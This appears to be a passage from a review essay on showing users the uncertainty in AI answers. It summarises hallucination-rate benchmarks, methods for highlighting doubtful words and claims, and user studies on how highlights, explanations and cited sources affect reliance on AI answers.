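Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test that penalises wrong guesses. It had 6,000 questions on 42 topics and measured both factual recall and the recognition of gaps in knowledge. The authors work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones, and neither rewards nor penalises a refusal to answer. It also reports what the company calls the hallucination rate:

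> wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model fails to answer correctly. It varies widely between leading models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at medium effort, and Gemini 4 Argon, at high effort, had the lowest rate, 4%. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison predates the current version of the test, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. Accuracy rose only modestly between the two models, so most of the drop came from how the model handled questions it could not answer.

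Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the best overall score at maximum effort, with 79% of answers right and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, about 12% of its answers were wrong and 9% were partial or withheld. Its rate of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right would then be about 57%. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%, so a low rate does not show that a model knows a lot.

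Whether a user is better off with a model that knows more or one that declines to answer more often depends on how much harm wrong answers do. Fable 5.2 gives 79 right answers and 12 wrong ones per hundred questions. An imaginary, more cautious model might answer 60 correctly and guess wrongly on 4% of the rest, which is fewer than two wrong answers. A user who accepts every answer gets 19 more right answers from Fable 5.2 but also about ten more wrong ones, so the cautious model is better once a wrong answer does nearly twice as much harm as a right answer does good. A user who checks doubtful answers might prefer a model that gives its best guess and marks it as a guess. The published definition of the hallucination rate doesn't treat marked guesses separately, so a developer who optimises for it has more reason to withhold uncertain answers than to hedge them well.

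## Highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer

Highlighting can show which parts of a long answer are doubtful, which a hedge at the top does not. The software colours the words or phrases where the model's uncertainty was highest, much as a spell-checker underlines misspelt words, so readers can check those first. Like hedges, highlights help only if errors are more likely to be marked than correct text and readers act on the marks.

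### How software computes the highlights

The usual method starts from token probabilities. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, describe a typical version. The software first discards tokens that carry no meaning of their own, such as punctuation marks. Many words consist of several tokens ("uncertainty" may be "un", "certain" and "ty"), so the software takes the logarithm of each fragment's probability, averages the logarithms within each word, and converts the average into a score:

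> uncertainty score = 1 − exp(mean log probability of the word's fragments)

The score is close to 0 for a word the model was almost certain to write and close to 1 for one it was very unlikely to write. Because the formula averages over a word's fragments, long words do not score higher just because they have more of them. The software then colours words that score above a threshold, using a darker red for higher scores. In Villavicencio and colleagues' interface, users could move the threshold and see a word's exact score by pointing at it.

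Suppose a model writes, "The celebrated engineer Brunel designed the Clifton Suspension Bridge, which opened in 1859." The bridge opened in 1864; another Brunel bridge opened in 1859. The model might have given four of the words the following probabilities, which are invented for this example.

| Word | Probability of each fragment | Mean log probability | Uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| celebrated | 0.12 | −2.12 | 0.88 |
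| Brunel | 0.95, 0.99, 0.99 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| opened | 0.45 | −0.80 | 0.55 |
| 1859 | 0.98, 0.40 | −0.47 | 0.37 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the software colours "celebrated" and "opened", which are both fine, and leaves the wrong year unmarked. The model gave "celebrated" a low probability only because "famous", "Victorian" or no adjective at all would have fitted equally well. It gave "18" a probability of 0.98 and "59" a probability of 0.40, so the whole year had a probability of only 39%. The software misses the year because averaging across the two parts lowers its score from 0.61 to 0.37. A threshold of 0.3 would catch the year but also colour more harmless words.

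### Doubt about wording and doubt about facts

In computer code, a correct token can have a low probability because a programmer can give a new variable almost any name. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model's code contains "1" where it needs "-1". Highlighting low-probability tokens marks the function's name, which could have been many things but is not necessarily wrong, and this draws the programmer's attention away from the bug.

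Newer methods try to measure doubt about the content instead. One is to ask the model the same question many times and see whether its answers agree. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SPANUQ*, generate one main answer and 20 varied ones. A second language model splits the main answer into separate claims and judges, for each claim, whether each of the 20 supports it, contradicts it or does not mention it. The score is then

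> uncertainty of a claim = samples that contradict it ÷ (samples that support it + samples that contradict it)

If three samples support a date, nine contradict it and eight leave it out, its score is 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75. Differences in wording no longer affect the score, since the judge compares meanings. The drawback is that methods that rely on repeated sampling take 10 to 20 times as much computing as a single answer.

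Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a probe, a small add-on network, to predict these scores from the numbers the language model computes internally while writing a single answer. The probe also finds where each claim begins and ends, and it adds less than 3% to the processing time. In the sentence "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901", it can give a low score to "Polish physicist" and a high score to "1901", which is the wrong year. A token-based method would give a moderate score to the correct word "physicist" because other words could have followed "Polish".

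To measure the benefit, the researchers had five people judge 2,000 claims written by one model, Qwen3-14B. They found 18.6% of the claims wrong. Setting aside the fifth of the claims that the probe rated most uncertain cut the error rate among the rest to 10.5%. Doing the same with token entropy, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over the possible next tokens, cut it only to 15.2%. In a text of 100 claims with about 19 errors, 20 highlights would therefore mark about ten errors if placed using the probe, six using token entropy, and four at random. About half of the probe's highlights would still fall on correct claims. The probe also needs access to the model's internals, so an outside developer could not use it with a closed commercial model.

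Vasconcelos and colleagues instead tried to predict which tokens a user would want to change. They had programmers correct a model's code and gave each token a score equal to the share of programmers who edited it. An arbitrary variable name scores low because few people bother to change it, while a bug scores high. Another method for code, *R-U-SURE?*, samples random completions from the model to find the uncertain regions of a suggestion.

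### Highlighted measurements in a shopping task

The strongest evidence for highlighting comes from *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), which reports two online experiments run in 2023. In the first, 90 people imagined running a delivery service in a city. For each of five pairs of SUVs, they had to choose the one with more cargo space relative to its length. Some used an ordinary search engine, and the others used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered in prose, without links.

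The last pair was the same for everyone and included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The model tended to give this car's cargo space with the rear seats up, although the task required the figure with them folded down.

| | Ordinary search | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Queries per task | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Right choices, first four tasks | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Right choices, last task | 93% | 47% |
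| Rating of the experience (out of 5) | 3.10 | 4.41 |

The AI tool halved the time people took and did no measurable harm when its answers were right. On the last task, 27 of the 51 people in the AI group received a wrong answer, and all of them chose the wrong car. The other 24 received a right answer and chose the right car. Whether people got a right answer depended largely on how they phrased the question. Most of those misled by a single query had pasted in the wording of the task, whereas those who got a right answer from a single query had tended to rewrite it. Nobody who received a wrong answer then asked about one car or one measurement separately. Afterwards, the AI group rated its results as reliable as the search group rated theirs.

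#### The second experiment

The researchers then tested whether highlighting would prompt people to check the tool's answers. They gave 120 new participants three such tasks and the same kind of AI tool. This version used the older GPT-3 because token probabilities were not available for GPT-3.5. One group saw plain text. A second group saw a measurement in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. A third group saw the same red highlighting, with the remaining measurements in green.

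This version avoids both faults in the bridge example. It colours only measurements, which can be worded in only a few ways. It also uses one token per number, usually the part before the decimal point ("47" in "47.2"), so a fragment that is easy to predict cannot hide an uncertain one.

Spatharioti and colleagues also arranged for the errors to come with low confidence. They gave the model the true measurements, hidden from participants, for every query except the first one in the third task. On that query, the model had to rely on its training and often gave a wrong figure to which it assigned a low probability.

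| Third task | No highlights | Red only | Red and green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choices | 26% | 53% | 58% |
| Queries per person | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Rated reliability, all tasks (out of 5) | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Rated experience, all tasks (out of 5) | 4.2 | 3.9 | 3.7 |

Highlighting at least doubled the share of right choices by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Among people with highlights who began by asking for a direct comparison of the two cars, 5 of 24 asked a meaningful follow-up question in the second task, where the first answer was right. In the third task, where the first answer was often wrong, 15 of 31 did so. Without highlights, only 2 of 19 did so on either task. People with highlights made the extra effort mostly when there was an error to find, which a standing warning cannot achieve. They took longer on the third task, and their ratings of the tool fell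 slightly, though not significantly. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest loss of satisfaction.

Even so, more than 40% of the people with highlights chose the wrong car, and about half of those who had asked for the direct comparison did not follow up. The set-up also favored the design. The researchers made sure that the errors were marked in red, and participants could get the correct answer by asking the same tool one more question. A real chatbot may repeat or defend its error, as the one in Liu and colleagues' study did. The experiment shows that people notice well-placed highlights and often act on them, but not how well an ordinary system would place them.

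### Highlighted words in medical answers

Bo and colleagues included highlighting in their comparison of several designs. Villavicencio and colleagues compared different ways of showing uncertainty within an answer. They based the highlights on the model's own probabilities, without adjusting them or choosing answers for which they worked well. Their 192 participants, most of them university graduates without medical jobs, answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini's answers, half of which were wrong. All participants could open the links in an answer or use a search panel beside it.

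The researchers formed four groups of 48. The first saw no information about uncertainty, and the second saw the red-shaded words described above. The third saw a single bar with the model's estimate of its uncertainty about the whole answer. The fourth saw a diagram that divided the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with an uncertainty estimate from the model.

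| | None shown | Whole answer | Reasoning steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| – where the AI was right | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| – where the AI was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

Highlighting words significantly raised agreement with the AI, by about six percentage points both when its answers were right and when they were wrong. This increased overreliance, reduced underreliance, and left accuracy unchanged. None of the other displays improved accuracy either.

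Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the shading reassured people about details. When only a few words are red, the rest of the answer can seem correct. The type of error may matter too. A wrong yes-or-no answer to a medical question may contain no unlikely words, since every step of a mistaken explanation can be phrased predictably. Some participants called the shading an "attention guide" and others called it "visual noise".

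#### Less checking with the reasoning diagram

The diagram of reasoning steps led people to check less. They ran a web search in 24.7% of cases, compared with 34.2% in the group that saw no uncertainty information, and they reported relying on the AI's answer more often (74.3% against 67.5%). They did not agree with the AI more, and they were less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues think people treated the diagram itself as a check. One participant said the tool had already summarised "all key information".

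Link clicks also seem to have fallen, but the size of the fall is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. In the main comparison, people clicked a link in 31.8% of cases with the diagram and 55.7% without it. A later passage puts the rate with the diagram at 11.8% where the AI was right and 20.4% where it was wrong, which cannot average 31.8%. The paper's table has a third set of figures, roughly 20% and 37% with the diagram and 39% and 85% without any uncertainty information. The confidence interval for the 85% figure runs up to 103.3%, which is impossible for a share of cases. Some of the figures may count clicks instead of cases in which people clicked. The direction is probably right, because all the versions have few clicks with the diagram and the search data point the same way.

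The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the level of detail from the effect of the display. The shaded words used token probabilities, whereas the bar and the diagram used the model's stated estimates of its own uncertainty. The diagram of arguments also looked very different from a paragraph with words shaded red. The researchers defend these differences by arguing that each level of detail needs its own method and display. But people may have searched less because the arguments were laid out neatly, whether or not the diagram included uncertainty scores.

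These results are compatible with those of the shopping experiment because the two studies tested highlighting under very different conditions. Spatharioti and colleagues marked a few numbers, made sure the marks fell on errors, and gave people an easy way to find the right figure. Villavicencio and colleagues marked words throughout an explanation without ensuring that the marks fell on errors, and asked questions that were hard to check. One of their participants reported carefully checking the answers by web search but still got only half of them right. The experiments suggest that highlighting helps only when the marks are accurate and people can feasibly check the answer, and that otherwise it can make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

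### Predicted edits in code

Vasconcelos and colleagues compared two kinds of highlight on the same code. Thirty programmers at a large technology company completed three short programming tasks, each starting from code written by OpenAI's Codex model. They worked without highlights, with highlights on the tokens of lowest probability, and with highlights on the tokens that other programmers had been most likely to edit. One task was to convert a number to base 7, and Codex's code added an extra zero to every result.

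Highlighting the tokens people were likely to edit helped them finish faster and focus their changes on the marked places, and they found these highlights more useful. Highlighting low-probability tokens was no better than no highlighting on any of several measures. Since both versions coloured tokens in the same code, the difference must come from which tokens they coloured. This experiment is the clearest evidence that the usefulness of highlighting depends on the score used to choose what to highlight.

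The successful version relied on information that a real product would lack. The researchers had nine other programmers correct the same three pieces of code, six for each piece, and highlighted what they had changed, so the highlights were close to an answer key. Every piece of code also contained errors, so the experiment did not test the effect of highlights on code that is already right, where every highlight is a false alarm.

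A commercial system would have to predict edits to code that nobody has corrected yet. Vasconcelos and colleagues propose learning to do so from records of programmers' behaviour, which large companies already collect. *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?* (2026) gives some reason for caution. It used more than 24 million interactions in programming software to adjust models' confidence so that it better matched whether developers accepted their suggestions. A single adjustment for all developers did not consistently make the confidence more useful, though adjusting it for individual developers could help when there was enough data about them. Acceptance is also an imperfect target, because developers sometimes accept code that is wrong. In *Visual uncertainty highlighting*, a page of design guidance, Microsoft presents highlighting the code that programmers are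 predicted to edit as an example to follow. But it warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises developers to test them with their actual users.

### What users say they prefer

In both studies of code, programmers preferred colours to numbers. Those in Vasconcelos and colleagues' study found exact probabilities distracting. They wanted highlights precise enough to locate an error but few enough not to overwhelm them, and they asked for an explanation of each highlight and control over the threshold for highlighting.

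*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) compared six designs in two experiments with 208 IBM employees. Participants saw a question, a partly wrong answer, and a source text they were told to treat as true. In the first experiment, the answer listed films starring Beyoncé, and about half of its content was false. The designs coloured the whole answer on a scale from red to green, coloured only the doubtful parts, or added numerical scores. Each design had two versions, one that rated single terms and one that rated whole phrases.

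Participants liked the design that coloured every phrase best. On a seven-point scale, it also raised their trust in the system from 2.63 to 3.31 in the first experiment and from 2.75 to 3.67 in the second. It made answers seem easier to check than plain text did in the first experiment (4.74 against 4.29), but the difference in the second (5.03 against 4.81) was not significant. Numerical scores on single terms made checking seem harder in the second experiment, where the answers had more terms to mark.

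Trust rose even though much of the answer was false. Most participants had already noticed that the plain answer was inaccurate, and they trusted the system more once it marked its errors. The minority who had thought the plain answer accurate trusted the system less after seeing the colours. This pattern is sensible, but it comes from an exploratory analysis in which the minority numbered only 17 and 13 people.

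These results are all ratings, and Do and colleagues did not measure whether anyone found more errors or accepted fewer of them. The colours were also unusually accurate, because the researchers assigned them by hand in the first experiment and calculated them in the second by comparing the answer with a correct version, which a chatbot does not have. Designers can use the ratings to choose colours and the size of the marked passages, but the medical experiment shows that a display can raise agreement without raising accuracy.

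### Translators and transcript editors

People who correct machine-made text for a living, or at least as a task, differ from chatbot users because they intend to read every line anyway. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, studied professional translators revising machine translations from English into Italian and Dutch. The whole project involved 42 translators, of whom 24 did the main task. They worked on medical abstracts and social media posts without highlights or with one of three kinds:

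- highlights from a model trained on translation errors that people had marked;
- highlights based on the translation system's own uncertainty;
- highlights on passages that at least two of three earlier translators had changed.

The last kind of highlight came from human edits, so it represented the best that software could achieve. None of the three kinds made translators consistently faster. Differences between individual translators mattered much more than the highlights.

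The researchers also planted 13 serious errors in the texts, such as reversed negations and altered numbers. Translators with highlights corrected 16–20% more of these than translators without. Yet most translators said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and several found the highlights distracting. Even among those who had highlights based on human edits, only one said they made the work faster and easier. The translators may have undervalued a real benefit, since people rarely know what they would have missed. But there were only three translators for each kind of highlight in each language, so a few careful translators could have produced much of the difference.

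Highlights also changed how much translators edited. With them, translators working into Italian edited more, changing 12–16% of the text instead of about 5%. Those working into Dutch edited less, changing 9–11% instead of 14%, and concentrated on the marked passages. Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural differences may play a part, but the groups were so small that it is hard to be sure.

Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, found less benefit in speech transcripts. They first tested the confidence scores of nine speech-recognition systems. Even with the best threshold for each transcript, which nobody could know in advance, about half of the marked words were correctly transcribed and about half of the errors went unmarked. In a 466-word transcript with 28 errors (6% of the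 words), highlighting of this quality would mark roughly 28 words, of which 14 would be errors, and miss the other 14 errors.

Thirty-six people then corrected transcripts in real time while listening to the recording once. They removed 47% of the errors without highlights, 48% with a balanced threshold that marked about 4% of words, and 45% with a stricter one that marked 13–21%. None of these differences was significant. With the balanced threshold, people were more likely to change marked words than unmarked ones, so the highlights did attract attention. This effect was not detectable with the stricter threshold.

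About as many participants preferred no highlighting as preferred the balanced version, and very few liked the stricter one. Only 16 people commented on the highlights, but ten found them irritating and seven said they came to ignore them. Ignoring marks that are wrong half the time seems reasonable for someone who has to read every word anyway. Highlights might help more when editors have time to replay doubtful passages, which they did not have in this live task.

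### Confident errors and unmarked text

The most serious weakness of highlighting is that it cannot mark an error to which the model gives a high probability, such as a false date it learned from many web pages. Sampling does not solve the problem, because Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores cannot detect an error that recurs in every sample. People who checked the claims with the lowest scores still found 5.8% of them wrong. The 4Runner error in the first shopping experiment may have been of this kind, because the model confused two real measurements of the same car. GPT-3.5's token probabilities were not available, so nobody knows whether highlighting would have marked the figure that misled half of the tool's users.

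Missed errors do extra harm if readers assume unmarked text has been checked, a danger Zhang and colleagues also mention. The harm depends on what readers would have done without the highlights. Suppose again that a text has 100 claims, about 19 of them wrong, and the software marks 20. If readers with highlights check only the marked claims and every check succeeds, the error rates Zhang and colleagues measured give the following numbers.

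| What the reader would check without highlights | Errors found without highlights | Errors found with the probe's highlights | Errors found with token-entropy highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| 40 claims at random | 7 | 10 | 6 |
| Everything | 19 | 10 | 6 |

Highlights can't hurt a reader who would otherwise check nothing. A reader who would otherwise check everything saves four-fifths of the work by checking only the highlighted parts, but misses nearly half of the errors even with the better method. For readers in between, whether highlights help depends on how good they are. This may be why some of the translators decided to ignore the highlights and check each sentence after noticing errors that weren't highlighted. The same highlights could therefore help casual users of a chatbot but harm an editor or a doctor.

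No experiment described here directly measured whether highlighting some passages makes people check the others less. The Dutch translators' narrower editing and the greater acceptance of wrong answers in the medical experiment both suggest that it does, but both results have other possible explanations.

Warning users that unmarked words can be wrong may not be enough. Kuhn and colleagues gave their participants this warning, and the highlights still brought no gain. Colouring every phrase, as Do and colleagues' participants preferred, would at least show which passages the software has rated and which it has skipped. But if the colours are based on the model's own confidence, errors it is confident about will appear in green.

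## Explanations attached to answers

An explanation gives reasons for an answer, whereas hedges and highlights show how uncertain the answer is. The reasons might be the words that led a program to call a review positive, or the paragraph of supporting facts that a chatbot adds to a yes or no. Researchers hoped that explanations would help people catch errors, because readers would recognise a bad reason and reject the answer based on it.

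Early experiments seemed to support this, since people who saw AI recommendations with explanations made more accurate decisions than people working alone. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in nearly all of these studies, the AI alone was more accurate than people working either alone or with its help. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people agree with it more often raises their accuracy, including explanations they don't evaluate.

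### Explanations that raised agreement with wrong answers too

Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI about as accurate as its users. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers for three tasks, and about 100 remained in each condition after screening. In two tasks, participants judged whether beer or book reviews were mostly positive, with an AI that was right on 84% of the 50 reviews. In the third, they answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. The AI was right on 65% of these questions, and people in a pilot study were right on 67%.

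Some participants worked alone, while others saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage. Other groups saw an explanation as well. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that counted most towards the AI's verdict, or towards each of the two possible verdicts. For logic questions, it was an argument of up to two sentences for the recommended option, or for each of the top two. Participants earned more for right answers and learned after each question whether they had been right.

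The AI's advice improved accuracy, but adding explanations brought no measurable further gain. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the words behind its verdict. Adding explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer led people to accept more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong. This raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, effects that the overall scores don't show separately.

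Book reviews were an exception. For these, explanations raised participants' accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. The AI erred mostly on reviews that people found easy, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants noticed obvious mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less. In a sample of comments, 30% of participants in this task said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% for the logic questions.

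Poor explanations do not seem to have been the main problem. Some groups saw highlighted phrases that one of the researchers had picked by hand. More people found these useful than the AI's highlights (53% against 38% for beer reviews), but the groups that saw them were not significantly more accurate.

A more likely problem is that the explanations of wrong answers often contained no errors. If a review opens with praise and ends with a complaint, an explanation that highlights the praise is accurate, but a reader who stops there will miss the complaint. For the logic questions, the researchers wrote an argument for every option, right or wrong, in the same tone and at similar length. Few participants used the explanations to look for errors anyway. In the comments analysed, 138 people mentioned using the explanations, but only 17 mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning, and another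 29 used them to read faster.

Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining both possible answers only when the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often on those questions, as intended, but their final accuracy did not improve. They still had to work out the right answer themselves and catch the errors the AI made with high confidence.

### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that earlier studies had used the wrong tasks. If an explanation takes as much effort to check as the question takes to answer, it doesn't make the AI's answer easier to check, so people will still skip checking. A short review is easy to judge without help, and an argument about a logic question is nearly as hard to follow as the question itself. They predicted that explanations would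 reduce overreliance when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to check.

To test this, researchers had people find the way out of a maze with four possible exits. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time. In the basic version, the explanation was a line drawn from the start to the recommended exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, the line passed through a wall, so participants could catch the error by following the line instead of searching the whole maze. The five experiments involved 731 people, and the researchers used some people's results in more than one comparison.

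| What the researchers varied | People compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the maze, with or without a drawn path | 340 | The path reduced overreliance in large mazes, with no clear effect in small or medium ones |
| Drawn path or written directions | 340 | Written directions led to more overreliance in medium and large mazes |
| How obvious the path made an error (large mazes) | 286 | The most obvious version brought overreliance to 0% |
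| Bonus of 1 or 50 cents per right answer (large mazes) | 114 | The larger bonus reduced overreliance, and so did the path |
| How much pay people would give up for an explanation | 76 | More in medium mazes than in small ones, and more for a drawn path than for directions |

The small mazes had 10 squares on each side, the medium ones 25 and the large ones 50. Without explanations, people accepted more wrong answers in medium mazes than in small ones, presumably because the answers took more work to check. In the large mazes, the drawn path also raised overall accuracy, so people were not just rejecting more answers of every kind. Vasconcelos and colleagues had not planned this accuracy analysis in advance.

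The written directions ("left, up, right, up…") described the same route through the same wall, but participants had to trace it onto the maze step by step. They accepted as many wrong answers with the directions as with no explanation. An explanation that contains a clear error may therefore not help people reject a wrong answer if the error takes too much work to find.

In the third experiment, the researchers made errors easier to see. For 16 people the path stopped when it reached a wall, and for 15 others it turned blue after crossing one. None of those 15 accepted a wrong answer, but that covers only about 45 decisions if each person saw three wrong answers, as the design implies. Software that can turn a path blue where it crosses a wall has also already found the error and could withhold the answer instead. Still, the result shows that people readily reject an AI's answer once its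 error is obvious, which counts against the idea that overreliance is an unavoidable habit.

Raising the bonus reduced overreliance less than adding the explanation did. On the scale of the researchers' statistical models, a fifty-fold larger bonus reduced overreliance by 0.93, and the drawn path reduced it by 2.47. Paying people for right answers also helped only a little in Marcoccia and colleagues' film experiments.

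The last experiment measured how much people valued explanations. Participants repeatedly chose between earning 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's recommendation and earning fewer for one that also had an explanation. The lower offer started at 50 credits and moved up or down after each choice, towards the point where the participant would be equally happy with either option. People could evidently tell which explanations saved them work, since they would give up about 17 more credits for a drawn path in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more for a drawn path than for written directions.

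These results limit Bansal and colleagues' finding without contradicting it. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave every wrong answer an explanation that was visibly wrong, and they acknowledge that real systems do not provide such perfect explanations. They also reinterpreted why earlier experiments failed without repeating those experiments with harder reviews or simpler arguments. Effort alone does not explain the result for beer reviews, because the highlighted words took almost no effort to read but did not show whether the verdict was wrong.

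### Explanations written by language models

A language model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) used this ability to prepare an experiment for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They asked ChatGPT why the right answer to a question was correct, then why the wrong answer was correct, and each time it wrote a paragraph of supporting details. These paragraphs were similar to the ones it wrote when asked only the question.

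An explanation attached to an answer gives reasons to believe the answer, but it may not describe how the model arrived at it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes three qualities of an explanation: faithfulness (it reflects the model's computation), plausibility (it makes sense to people) and utility (it helps people achieve their goals). Users easily mistake a plausible explanation for a faithful one. Kim and colleagues first observed 16 people answering questions with ChatGPT, and nine of them thought its explanations were at least partly accurate accounts of how it had reached its answers.

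Asking for more explanation did not help these 16 people much. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of their tasks, and they ended up agreeing with nine of those wrong answers. They then repeated the tasks with follow-up requests, such as for a step-by-step explanation or for reasons the answer might be wrong. Their final answers changed in only three of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in eight.

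#### The experiment with 308 people

In the main experiment, 308 adults in the United States each answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Each question came with an answer from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. The answer came with or without an explanation, and with or without three links to sources. Each participant saw every combination of right or wrong answer, explanation and links once. The researchers let participants open the links but told them not to search the web, and did not tell them whether their answers were right.

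| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right AI answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong AI answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Confidence after a wrong AI answer (out of 7) | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |
| Follow-up question after a right AI answer | 71.4% | 28.2% | 34.4% | 12.7% |
| Follow-up question after a wrong AI answer | 65.3% | 27.6% | 47.1% | 25.6% |

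When participants saw only the answer, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions with surprising answers. Adding an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong answers by almost 5. It also made participants much less likely to write a follow-up question, by a similar amount for right and wrong answers. Part of the effect on acceptance came from suspicion of unexplained answers, as 28 participants wrote that they had gone against the AI when it gave no explanation.

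Sources shown without an explanation, by contrast, raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. A design against overreliance should have both effects, although people still accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers. Sources also increased the time people spent on a question, from 0.89 to 1.39 minutes when the answer was wrong but only from 1.05 to 1.24 minutes when it was right. Some people probably took time to resolve a conflict between the answer and a source, and 45 said in their comments that they had rejected an answer because of such a conflict.

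Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and people opened a link in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who ignored the links and 19.5% for those who had none. People chose for themselves whether to click, so the links may not explain all of the difference. People also spent longer on a question when they clicked (2.11 minutes) than when they did not (1.08 minutes). Kim and colleagues had taken the links from the AI search engine Perplexity and found them all to be real and relevant, whereas chatbots sometimes cite pages that do not exist or do not support the claim.

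The best format depends on how often the AI is right. In the experiment, the AI was right half the time, and people were most accurate with sources alone (52.6%, compared with 51.5% with sources and an explanation). If the same acceptance rates held for an AI that is right 90% of the time, people would be right about 63% of the time with the answer only, 69% with sources, 72% with an explanation and 74% with both. All four figures are far below the 90% that people would reach by accepting every answer. Adding an explanation to sources would improve accuracy once the AI is right more than about 57% of the time. These projections are rough, because the questions were unusually misleading and people would probably treat a more reliable system differently.

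#### Explanations that contradicted themselves

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. For example, Theta answered yes to the question about Brazil, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for South America, which puts Brazil's share at just under half. People accepted 83.3% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent, 69.7% when it contradicted itself, and about 73% when there was no explanation. Consistent explanations therefore increased overreliance, while contradictions seem to have roughly cancelled out the persuasive effect of an explanation.

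Seven in ten people still accepted an answer when the explanation beside it contradicted it. The researchers limited the explanations to one paragraph, and spotting the contradictions required no special knowledge. Contradictions would probably be harder to notice in a longer or more technical answer. The comparison is also based on only three questions with contradictory explanations, which may have differed from the others in other ways.

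### Fact-checking with convincing errors

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations with the evidence behind them. Eighty people each judged 20 claims, half of them true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia, trying to make them as deceptive as possible. One group saw only the claims. The other groups also saw either ten passages retrieved from Wikipedia, an explanation by GPT-3.5 of why the claim was true or false, both of these, or a pair of explanations arguing for and against the claim. GPT-3.5 worked from the same passages, and its verdict was right 78% of the time.

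| Accuracy | Claim only | Passages | Explanation | Passages and explanation | For and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the AI's verdict was right | 61% | 79% | 87% | 87% | 73% |
| Where the AI's verdict was wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% | 43% | 56% |

Overall, people scored 74% with explanations and 73% with passages, but they took 1.0 minute per claim with explanations and 2.5 minutes with passages. When the AI was wrong, however, people with explanations did worse than people with no help. They also spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on those with right ones, so they do not seem to have noticed which explanations needed more care.

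When people rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason (40.7% of cases) was that it contradicted itself. For example, one true claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 called the claim false, then reported that Hughes had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. One participant noted that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim. People who also had the passages caught errors mainly by using them (63.5% of cases) and less often by noticing contradictions (15.9%).

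#### Arguments for and against

Showing arguments on both sides removed the overreliance but lowered accuracy from 87% to 73% when the AI was right. At these rates, two-sided explanations lead to higher overall accuracy than one-sided ones only if the AI is right less than 60% of the time. The AI in this experiment was right 78% of the time, so two-sided explanations would bring overall accuracy to about 69%, compared with the 74% that people reached with one-sided explanations.

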